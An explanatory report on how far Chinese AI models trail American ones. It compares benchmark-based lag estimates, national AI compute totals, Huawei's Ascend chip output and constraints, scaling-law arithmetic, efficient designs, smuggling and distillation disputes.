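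The two institutes also charted cyber capability over time, including K3's, but they don't state a lag in months. K3's position is based only on ExploitBench, and they give it a wider margin of error than the other models. UK AISI has separately estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. CAISI's figure of four months for GLM-5.2 is consistent with that range, though the lag on cyber tasks may differ from the overall lag.

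### Why the measures disagree

The measured gap depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. CAISI said that V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, from April and May 2026, while CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, from February.

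Developers can choose to report the tests on which their models do well, and the training data may include the test questions or close copies of them. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may also raise scores on familiar kinds of test. Private tests reduce these problems, and V4 Pro did badly on both of the tests that CAISI regarded as uncontaminated. But its worst result came on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so test secrecy can't fully explain its weak results. Developers may have put less effort into hacking puzzles than into the standard software test, where V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5.

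Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026, using a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce ratings much like those in chess. If the leader's rating is around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer roughly 56% of the time. Both models handle many everyday questions well enough that voters can judge only style and small errors. The vote can therefore be almost even when one model is much better at hacking.

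Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put China's AI gap with the US at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3%, another record low, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

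These figures can be consistent with a lag of several months. In July, Kimi K3 scored 5.2 points below the leading American model on Epoch AI's index. That gap was 3% of the American model's score, and it corresponded to a lag of about five months. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI had set all its scores 100 points lower, the same gap would be 8%. Percentages can show change over time on one fixed scale, but 3% alone doesn't show that the two countries are nearly equal.

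Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models is the hardest to interpret. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points since January, which it reported as four months. But the frontier gains about 14 points a year, so eight points take nearly seven months. Epoch AI also likened the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

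So the four-month lag can't be a simple conversion of the eight-point gap. It also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another, and a more generous rule shortens the lag without changing any model's score. Even the one-point tolerance in the US–China comparison shortens it by 26 days at the current pace. Comparing the four months with the earlier average of seven therefore doesn't show that China has nearly halved its lag. The two figures also cover different groups, Chinese models and open-weight models, which only partly overlap because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and some open-weight models are American.

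Epoch AI and CAISI mostly compare models by release date, but companies use their models internally before releasing them. If an American company tests a finished model for six months before releasing it, release dates will understate its lead by six months, unless Chinese companies wait equally long.

Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of the effect. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, and CAISI tested it alongside GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, about half the score of the best publicly available American model in the results but little more than a third of Mythos Preview's 57%. Outsiders know even less about what Chinese companies hold back, so it's hard to correct for this in either direction.

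### Can a government body judge its rival's models?

The first complaint about CAISI is that outsiders can't check tests they haven't seen. PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark, and as of May CAISI had only promised to describe it in depth. If its tasks happen to suit American models, for example because CAISI's staff used American models while developing them, outsiders couldn't tell.

CAISI has a good reason for the secrecy, since developers could train on the tasks if they were published. It also committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. CAISI publishes the score on every benchmark, seven of the nine in the V4 test are public, and an independent foundation runs ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro is also free to download, so a sceptic with enough computing power could repeat most of the work.

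The other complaint is that CAISI has something to gain from finding that Chinese models lag. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces chip controls against China, and the White House told it to evaluate Chinese models in the administration's action plan. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The announcement led with DeepSeek's weaknesses in performance, cost, security and adoption, and included a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates".

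The way CAISI ran the tests is fairly reassuring, however. It used the settings each model's developer recommends, gave every model the same budget and tools, and reproduced some of the developers' own results to check its setup. For GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's special prompt on the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It has also published findings that Washington might not have welcomed, such as that V4 Pro had lower costs and that GLM-5.2 was probably the world's best open-weight model at its release.

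Any bias in CAISI's estimate is more likely to come from its choice of subjects than from its scoring. As an American security agency, CAISI naturally cares about hacking, where Chinese models are weak. Giving most of the weight to mathematics and science questions could produce a much smaller gap from the same scores. The best evidence against such a bias is that scores from Epoch AI, a private institute with a different set of tests, also put V4 Pro eight to nine months behind.

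### Has the lag narrowed or widened?

China's best models have mostly been four to eight months behind the best US models in the two years since DeepSeek-R1. The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026 and seems to have widened again in the autumn.

In December 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's model from the summer. It was still weaker at hacking and software tasks than Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. By July 2026, Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's general index, and several American companies had no model that scored higher.

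By late November the gap had widened to 18 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. In April the gap had been six points, with GPT-5.5 at 60 and two Chinese open-weight models at 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

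Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two measurements and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up, so it would be wrong to say that the gap tripled. But the order of the companies also changed. A Chinese model was ahead of Google and Meta on one index in July, and its successor was behind both on another in November. The choice of index seems unlikely to account for all of that.

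Epoch AI's most recent estimate, as Tom's Hardware reports it, puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. By late November, neither was its country's best model, so the estimate was already a little out of date. Around the same time, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours said that China's best models match the scores of American models from six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave a gap of six to seven months in early December, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work so closely. All three figures may well come from Epoch AI's index, in which case they are not independent estimates.

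Some of the increase since July is also because the lag normally grows between releases. K3's lag had already reached 6.8 months by 1 September, so a lag of six to seven months in November doesn't by itself show that Chinese companies have slowed down.

Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag will reach as much as nine months, partly because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. The forecast starts from Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month lag for open-weight models and adds the expected effects of tighter rules and better defences against distillation. One strong Chinese release could make it look wrong within weeks, as Kimi K3 did with many predictions in July.

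Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes that evaluations have shown a Chinese lag throughout the past year, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up or even winning. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian attributes this partly to people mistaking resources for useful capabilities. The electron gap makes this mistake easy. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, but Chinese models remained about half a year behind for the following two years.

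The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays steady. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training improved by about six points a year. A seven-month lag amounts to three and a half points at that pace and eight at the current one. Chinese companies must be improving nearly as fast as the American frontier to have stayed four to eight months behind it, but the same lag now leaves their users further behind the best available model.

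## How much AI computing power does each country have?

At the end of 2025, five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and all Chinese companies together owned a little over 5%. China's share rises to perhaps an eighth if it includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Huawei, the country's largest AI chipmaker, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as NVIDIA.

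### Counting chips by owner

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents so they can add them up. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that began shipping in 2022, and a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second counts as two H100s. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI estimates total sales of each kind of chip from company accounts, analysts and press reports, then divides them among the buyers. It simulates the result many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the median.

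Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Chinese companies own about 1 million. The claim that four American companies have more AI compute than all of China is therefore true but understated, since Google alone has about five times as much. The American lead in ownership also grew in 2024 and 2025. The share of the world's compute held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, and neither figure includes other large American owners such as xAI.

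These figures leave out two important sources of Chinese compute, smuggled chips and rented ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rented chips are left out because an American cloud company's chips count as American even when a Chinese start-up is using them.

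ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both, and reaches about 2.7 million by adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented compute. A colleague of its author then estimated how much compute China's AI work would require, and got 2.8 million. The close match isn't strong confirmation, because the colleague had already seen the first number and admits to a lot of guesswork.

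The most recent estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter chip controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the institute's study from October 2026, puts China's access at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's compute, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
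| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies bought legally | About 1 million |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggling | Legal and smuggled chips | 1.7 to 2 million |
| ChinaTalk | Legal, smuggled and rented chips | 2.7 million |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Legal, smuggled and rented chips | 4.6 million |

China's computing power is growing quickly, but so is the rest of the world's. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it kept growing at that pace, it reached about 47 million H100-equivalents by October 2026, and China's 4.6 million was about a tenth of the total. That share is no higher than the one-eighth ChinaTalk found, though the two estimates use different methods.

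In both countries, national totals also overstate how much compute goes into frontier models. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show people. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, about as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. The Institute for Progress, counting only compute for training, puts the American advantage at about 16 to one.

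### What the Chinese figures count

Chinese officials publish a total for "intelligent computing", meaning computers with AI chips, in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. The industry ministry's figure for June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*). Six months later, the National Data Administration's figure was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT.

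How many chips these figures represent depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number in a calculation. An H100 does about 0.00099 EFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Tao (2025) says in *China's AI compute centers* that the June figure is for 16-bit numbers. The December figure equals the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s if it is also for 16-bit numbers, or about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit ones.

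Comparisons of computing power depend on the numerical precision at which chips are measured. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that a popular measure of NVIDIA's progress compares 16-bit performance on old chips with 4-bit performance on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement.

If the official total measures 16-bit computing power, it is close to Epoch AI's estimate with smuggled chips included. The match could be a coincidence, because the official figure doubled in six months, which is hard to explain by new chips alone. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in all of 2025, and even if each had matched an H100, which none did, they would barely account for the increase. Imports and other Chinese chipmakers must explain part of it, but the two agencies may also have counted different things.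 The official claim is that China ranks second in the world.

Claims that China is ahead come from estimates of each country's share of the world's computing power. One estimate still in circulation, usually attributed to a Chinese government-linked institute, puts China's share of the world's intelligent computing at 39% and the United States' at 31%. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, has published similar estimates for years. The Hindu reported that an early edition of CAICT's white paper put China's share at 52% and the United States' at 19%.

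CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) shows how such shares can arise. It bases China's total for all kinds of computing on servers shipped over six years, including 500,000 AI servers, whether or not they are in use. A count of servers sold can also miss chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's, which make up almost 4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. CAICT's early papers came out before the huge American build-out that followed ChatGPT, and Epoch AI finds that China's share has fallen since.

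Neither 52% nor 39% is a plausible estimate of China's share today. If China had held 39% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, it would have owned nearly 8 million H100-equivalents, about five times what its government reported.

Some of China's compute also sits idle. Utilisation was as low as 20% at some of the data centres China rushed to build in 2023 and 2024, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. The monthly rent for a server of H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000, which suggests that the owners were struggling to find customers.

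This evidence is fairly weak. Introl sells data-centre services, and its article is not a survey. "Utilisation" can mean either the share of chips in use or the share of their theoretical speed that they reach, and even busy chips fall well short of that speed. The figure is also a poor guide to late 2026. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has since said that the company can't even meet demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Chips could sit idle despite this shortage if they are scattered among small centres, since a developer training a large model needs thousands of them in one place.

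American totals include some idle chips too. Epoch AI counts chips when the seller delivers them, and installing them and switching them on can take weeks or months.

### How Huawei makes an AI chip

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, can do 2 PFLOPS (thousandths of an EFLOPS) with 4-bit numbers, while NVIDIA's B300, from the Blackwell generation, can do 13.5. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI calculates that the Ascend is about half as fast with 8-bit numbers as NVIDIA's four-year-old H100.

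The Ascend 950 comes in two versions because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. A model answers a question in two stages. First it processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it generates the answer one piece at a time, fetching its parameters from memory again for each piece. The 950PR is for the first stage, where slower memory is enough, and the 950DT is for the second stage and has the faster memory. The 950DT moves data to and from memory half as fast as a B300, a much smaller gap than in arithmetic.

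Software makes the real gap wider than these specifications suggest. Programmers have spent many years improving NVIDIA's software, CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to NVIDIA's chips.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the processors. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese process that NVIDIA uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC can't buy the most advanced printing machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes, each of which can introduce defects.

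The share of chips that work is called the yield. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates a yield of around 20% for SMIC's newest processes. Tom's Hardware reports the same yield for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer that uses SMIC. These outside estimates are not fully consistent, because TrendForce lists Cambricon among the companies that use an older, more reliable SMIC process, which would likely have a yield above 20%.

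Yield also depends on size, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of small phone chips work, but only 12% of chips six times as large do. By the same formula, about 18% of the 665-square-millimetre pieces in Huawei's previous AI chip, the 910C, would work, compared with about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the Ascend 950. Huawei probably made the pieces smaller to increase yield.

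Even a 20% yield is not Huawei's main constraint. A standard wafer, the silicon disc on which SMIC prints chips, has room for about 140 chips of 400 square millimetres. If 20% of them work, each wafer provides 28, enough for 14 Ascend 950s, which use two each. Making the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 would therefore take about 6,400 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month that year. Only some of that capacity can run the newest process, and makers of phone chips want it too, but Huawei would need only about a tenth of the total.

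Memory is the tighter limit. Only one of the four rows in Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production depends on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or got from smugglers in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
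| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 |

Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in late 2024, before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT, which is expanding quickly from a very low base.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and NVIDIA to make 5.9 million. Because NVIDIA's chips are much faster, that is equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for NVIDIA, which puts Huawei's share at about 4%. At the high end of what Epoch AI considers plausible, the share would still be only 6%. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping export controls and also estimates Huawei's share at 4% for 2026. It assumes Huawei will make more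 chips, 2 million, but expects the share to fall to 2% in 2027.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. They come from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. But its conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, its output would still be only about 11% of NVIDIA's, compared with about 1% if it had no foreign memory.

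The outlook for 2030 is less certain. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA in 2028. Epoch AI's estimate covers only Huawei, and Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu are all making more AI chips. But they compete with Huawei for the same memory, so their growth adds less to the national total than it otherwise would.

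### How many Ascend chips match 100,000 NVIDIA chips?

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. NVIDIA's fastest network links the 72 GPUs in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips across 16 racks, and the company plans systems of 8,192 for late 2026. Those chips can't all communicate at full speed at once, so developers have to arrange the work so that most data moves between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers networking the area where Huawei competes best, but Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well its largest systems work.

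The number of Ascend 950s needed to replace 100,000 NVIDIA B300s depends on the task. For arithmetic, it takes 6.75 to match one B300, or 675,000 in all. For moving data to and from memory, it takes two 950DTs to match one B300, or 200,000 in all.

The extra electricity is harder to work out, because it depends on how much power an Ascend 950 uses. Its two pieces of silicon have about half the area of the B300's, so the figures below assume it uses half the power. At 100 kilowatts per Blackwell rack, each B300 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, so an Ascend would account for 0.7. The figures include the racks but not the cooling.

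| 100,000 NVIDIA chips | Their power | Ascend 950s needed | Ascend power |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, for arithmetic | 140 MW | 675,000 | 470 MW |
| B300, for memory traffic | 140 MW | 200,000 | 140 MW |
| Rubin, for arithmetic | 315 MW | 1,750,000 | 1,225 MW |
| Rubin, for memory traffic | 315 MW | 550,000 | 385 MW |

The Ascends would need three to four times as much power for work that is mostly arithmetic, such as training, but little or no more for the second stage of answering questions. These estimates are only as reliable as the 0.7-kilowatt figure, but national data also suggest that chips in China are less efficient. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that China has about 11% of the world's AI compute when measured in gigawatts, roughly twice its share when measured in computing power. Chips in China therefore use a bit more than twice as much electricity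 as chips elsewhere for the same amount of computing.

The number of chips it needs is a bigger problem for China than the power to run them. Matching the arithmetic speed of 100,000 Rubins would take more Ascends than Huawei will make in 2026. DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, and their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of about 24,000 B300s. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in early 2027 and should be about twice as fast as the 950, but Rubin is already 17.5 times as fast.

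All 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1 gigawatt at 0.7 kilowatts each, or perhaps 2 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. Even 2 gigawatts is less than 0.5% of the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024. China's electricity advantage is real, but it can't use most of that electricity for AI until it has many more chips.

### Sugon 8000 and LineShine

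In the summer of 2026, a cluster called Sugon 8000 began operating in Zhengzhou, in central China. Li, who visited it for the Global Times, describes it as China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The visit is decent evidence that Chinese companies can build, cool and run a system that large without foreign chips.

The number of chips in the cluster is limited evidence of total computing capacity, because it doesn't show how fast the chips are. If each chip does arithmetic as fast as an Ascend 950, the whole cluster has about as much computing power as 15,000 B300s.

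The Global Times article reports that the cluster could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for AI output if it did nothing else. If so, China could serve all its users with 1 to 2 million chips of the kind it uses. That seems possible for a country with access to several million H100-equivalents, but the claim comes from state media with no supporting calculation. It is also about running models for users, so it doesn't show that anyone can train a frontier model in Zhengzhou.

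LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer on the November 2026 TOP500 list, is even harder to compare with an AI data centre. The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge set of equations using 64-bit numbers. Scientists need that precision to simulate weather or nuclear weapons, but AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA has made 64-bit work a lower priority on its chips. The chips' 16-bit performance has doubled every 1.4 years, while their 64-bit performance has taken two to nearly four years to double. A high place on the list shows that China can build a fast scientific computer, but not how fast that computer would train a model. Companies also rarely enter their AI clusters for the ranking.

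### What each side is spending

Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT. At those prices, NVIDIA's 2026 output would be worth about $236 billion and Huawei's about $30 billion. Huawei's buyers would spend about an eighth as much as NVIDIA's and get less than a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Both totals are rough, since Rubin chips probably cost more than the B300 and Huawei's other chips less than the 950DT. NVIDIA's total also includes chips sold to customers worldwide.

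China's five-year computing programme is reportedly worth $295 billion, or $59 billion a year. At American prices of about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, that would buy about 1.5 gigawatts a year. China's costs will differ, because land and construction may be cheaper but each unit of computing costs more. At Epoch AI's prices, Huawei's Ascend chips cost about 3.4 times as much as Nvidia's B300 for the same arithmetic performance, but the two cost the same per unit of memory bandwidth.

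More money would be of limited help to China while its chipmakers are short of memory. America's supply is also vulnerable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all the computing power behind leading AI models comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan. If a war or an earthquake stopped production there, American companies would keep the chips they already own but would have trouble buying more at any price.

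## Does more compute produce a lead in capability?

More compute produces a lead, but at recent rates of progress the lead is short. A country with ten times its rival's training compute should be ten to 17 months ahead, and doubling that advantage would add only three to five months. China's best models trail by roughly seven or eight months, so Chinese companies do a little better than would be expected with a tenfold disadvantage. Efficient designs probably explain less of this than is commonly thought. American officials blame copying, which certainly happens, though its effect on the strongest Chinese models is hard to measure.

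### What developers do with the chips

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learns from. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022, in a paper about a model called Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data. If the developer balances model size and data well, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error above 1.69. Another tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left.

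The formula covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers also need compute to test ideas on small models before starting a large run. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 went to research, and only a small part to final training runs. A company with few chips therefore has less room for failed experiments and has to train smaller models.

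Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This takes a lot of compute because the model must generate every attempt. Developers were still doing fairly little of it in early 2025, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* gives this as one reason DeepSeek could train R1 so cheaply. He expected DeepSeek's shortage of compute to hurt it more as developers did more reinforcement learning.

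Chinese labs need chips to serve users as well as to train models, and the shortage is easiest to see in serving. DeepSeek admitted in April 2026 that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Moonshot also lacked chips and stopped accepting new users a few days after it launched Kimi K3. Limiting access doesn't lower a model's benchmark scores, so a comparison of models can miss much of the effect of a compute shortage.

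### How many months is a tenfold gap worth?

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year in both countries and that the leader always has ten times as much. The follower can train today with what the leader had when its own compute was a tenth of the present level. If k is the leader's advantage and g is the yearly growth factor, then:

lag in months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

With k = 10 and g = 5, the lag is about 17 months.

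Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. If both countries benefit at the same time, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3), and the lag falls to about 10 months. The leader still has ten times as much compute, but with faster progress, it passed the follower's present level more recently.

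If efficiency gains reach the follower six months late, the lag grows by about two and a half months.

| Leader's compute advantage | Lag with compute growth only | With efficiency gains shared at once | With gains six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 8 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 6 to 1 | 13 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 10 to 1 | 17 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 16 to 1 | 21 months | 12 months | 15 months |

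The size of the American compute advantage matters a lot, and nobody knows it well. If China has an eighth of the world's AI compute, including smuggled and rented chips, the five biggest American owners have nearly six times as much. That ratio predicts a Chinese lag of about eight months, which is what evaluators measure, so the difference in compute would explain the whole lag. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at 16 to one, which predicts a lag of 12 months or more. In that case, Chinese companies would be making up about five months by other means.

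The threefold figure for efficiency is also uncertain. Epoch AI's range is from a little under twofold to a little over fivefold, so a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of eight to 13 months. The formula also assumes that the ratio of compute between the two countries stays constant. If Chinese training compute grew threefold a year while American compute grew fivefold, the lag would lengthen by a little over two months every year.

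At these rates, each doubling of the American compute advantage adds only three months to the lead, which counts against the infrastructure argument. A two-year lead would require an advantage of 225 to one. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, thinks that closing the loopholes in export controls could produce a lead "measured in years, not months". That would require a far larger gap in compute than any current estimate, an end to the sharing of efficiency gains, or much slower progress. Slower progress lengthens the lead that a given advantage produces. If training compute only doubled each year, a tenfold gap would produce a lead of 15 months instead of ten.

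The quality of Kimi K3 is roughly consistent with this account. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the frontier. Mowshowitz thinks its later training was closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation, or copying another model's answers. The scaling law applies most directly to pretraining, where distillation helps least.

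### Efficient designs

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, is the main source of the idea that clever engineering can replace chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into small parts and sends each token to a few of them. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so V3 took far less compute to train than an ordinary model of its size. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on NVIDIA H800s, a chip made for China to comply with American export rules. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million.

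DeepSeek stated in its report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. Many readers still compared it with the entire budgets of American companies, which made the difference look much larger than it was. V3 was an efficient model, but it did not show that a company with $5.6 million could catch up with OpenAI.

Moonshot took the design further with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters and activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or about 50 billion parameters. Moonshot says that changes to the architecture, training method and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability as K2, which came out a year earlier, in July 2025. That improvement is slightly slower than the threefold annual trend. If American companies improved at the usual rate over the same period, K3's new design helped Moonshot keep pace but did not narrow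 the gap.

McGuire similarly takes DeepSeek V4 as a sign that Chinese developers are largely keeping up with efficiency gains that American companies are also making. V4 can handle a million tokens of text at once with a fraction of the resources V3 would have needed. If Moonshot alone had an invention that made it 2.5 times as efficient, that invention would be worth about four months. The leading American companies publish little about their designs, so outsiders can't easily tell which Chinese inventions they lack.

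Chinese developers, by contrast, publish a great deal. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted towards compute efficiency after the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022. They also counted forks, copies of a software project that other programmers make to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, forks of Chinese-linked language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American-linked ones.

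This is decent evidence that chip controls changed what Chinese researchers work on, although the timing alone can't prove the cause. It is weaker evidence that efficiency has made up for the missing chips. The fields that grew include compressing models, adapting them with little compute and running them on small devices. All of these help people use existing models with fewer resources, but none directly produces a better model. Jin and colleagues also found that outside developers can often improve an official open-weight model by training it further, but the benefit shrinks as models get larger.

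Open publication probably helps Chinese companies learn from one another and avoid duplicating work. It also helps American rivals such as Anthropic, whose engineers can read Moonshot's reports. Moonshot's engineers, however, have to infer Anthropic's methods from its products.

### Fewer projects and more chips than the official count

A Chinese company can narrow the gap by concentrating its compute on one model. Suppose an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one but uses 10% of it for its best model, while the Chinese company uses 30%. The American model gets only 3.3 times as much compute as the Chinese one, and the predicted lag falls from ten months to five. These percentages are invented, but companies such as Google also need compute for their advertising and search businesses, which DeepSeek and Moonshot don't have.

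A company that concentrates its compute on one model, however, has fewer chips for serving customers and for running the experiments behind the next model. Mowshowitz thinks making K3 so large was a good decision, but one that Moonshot can't repeat soon.

Chinese developers may also have better chips than they can legally buy. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted NVIDIA GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. Officials have also asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips. DeepSeek named its training chips in its V3 report but not in its V4 report. If the officials are right, restricted chips account for part of the progress that seemed to come from engineering around weaker hardware.

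### The accusations of distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a standard technique that American companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service prohibit. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

The stronger model's answers can serve as examples for another model to imitate, especially if they include the reasoning. The stronger model can also mark the other model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or write new problems for it to practise on.

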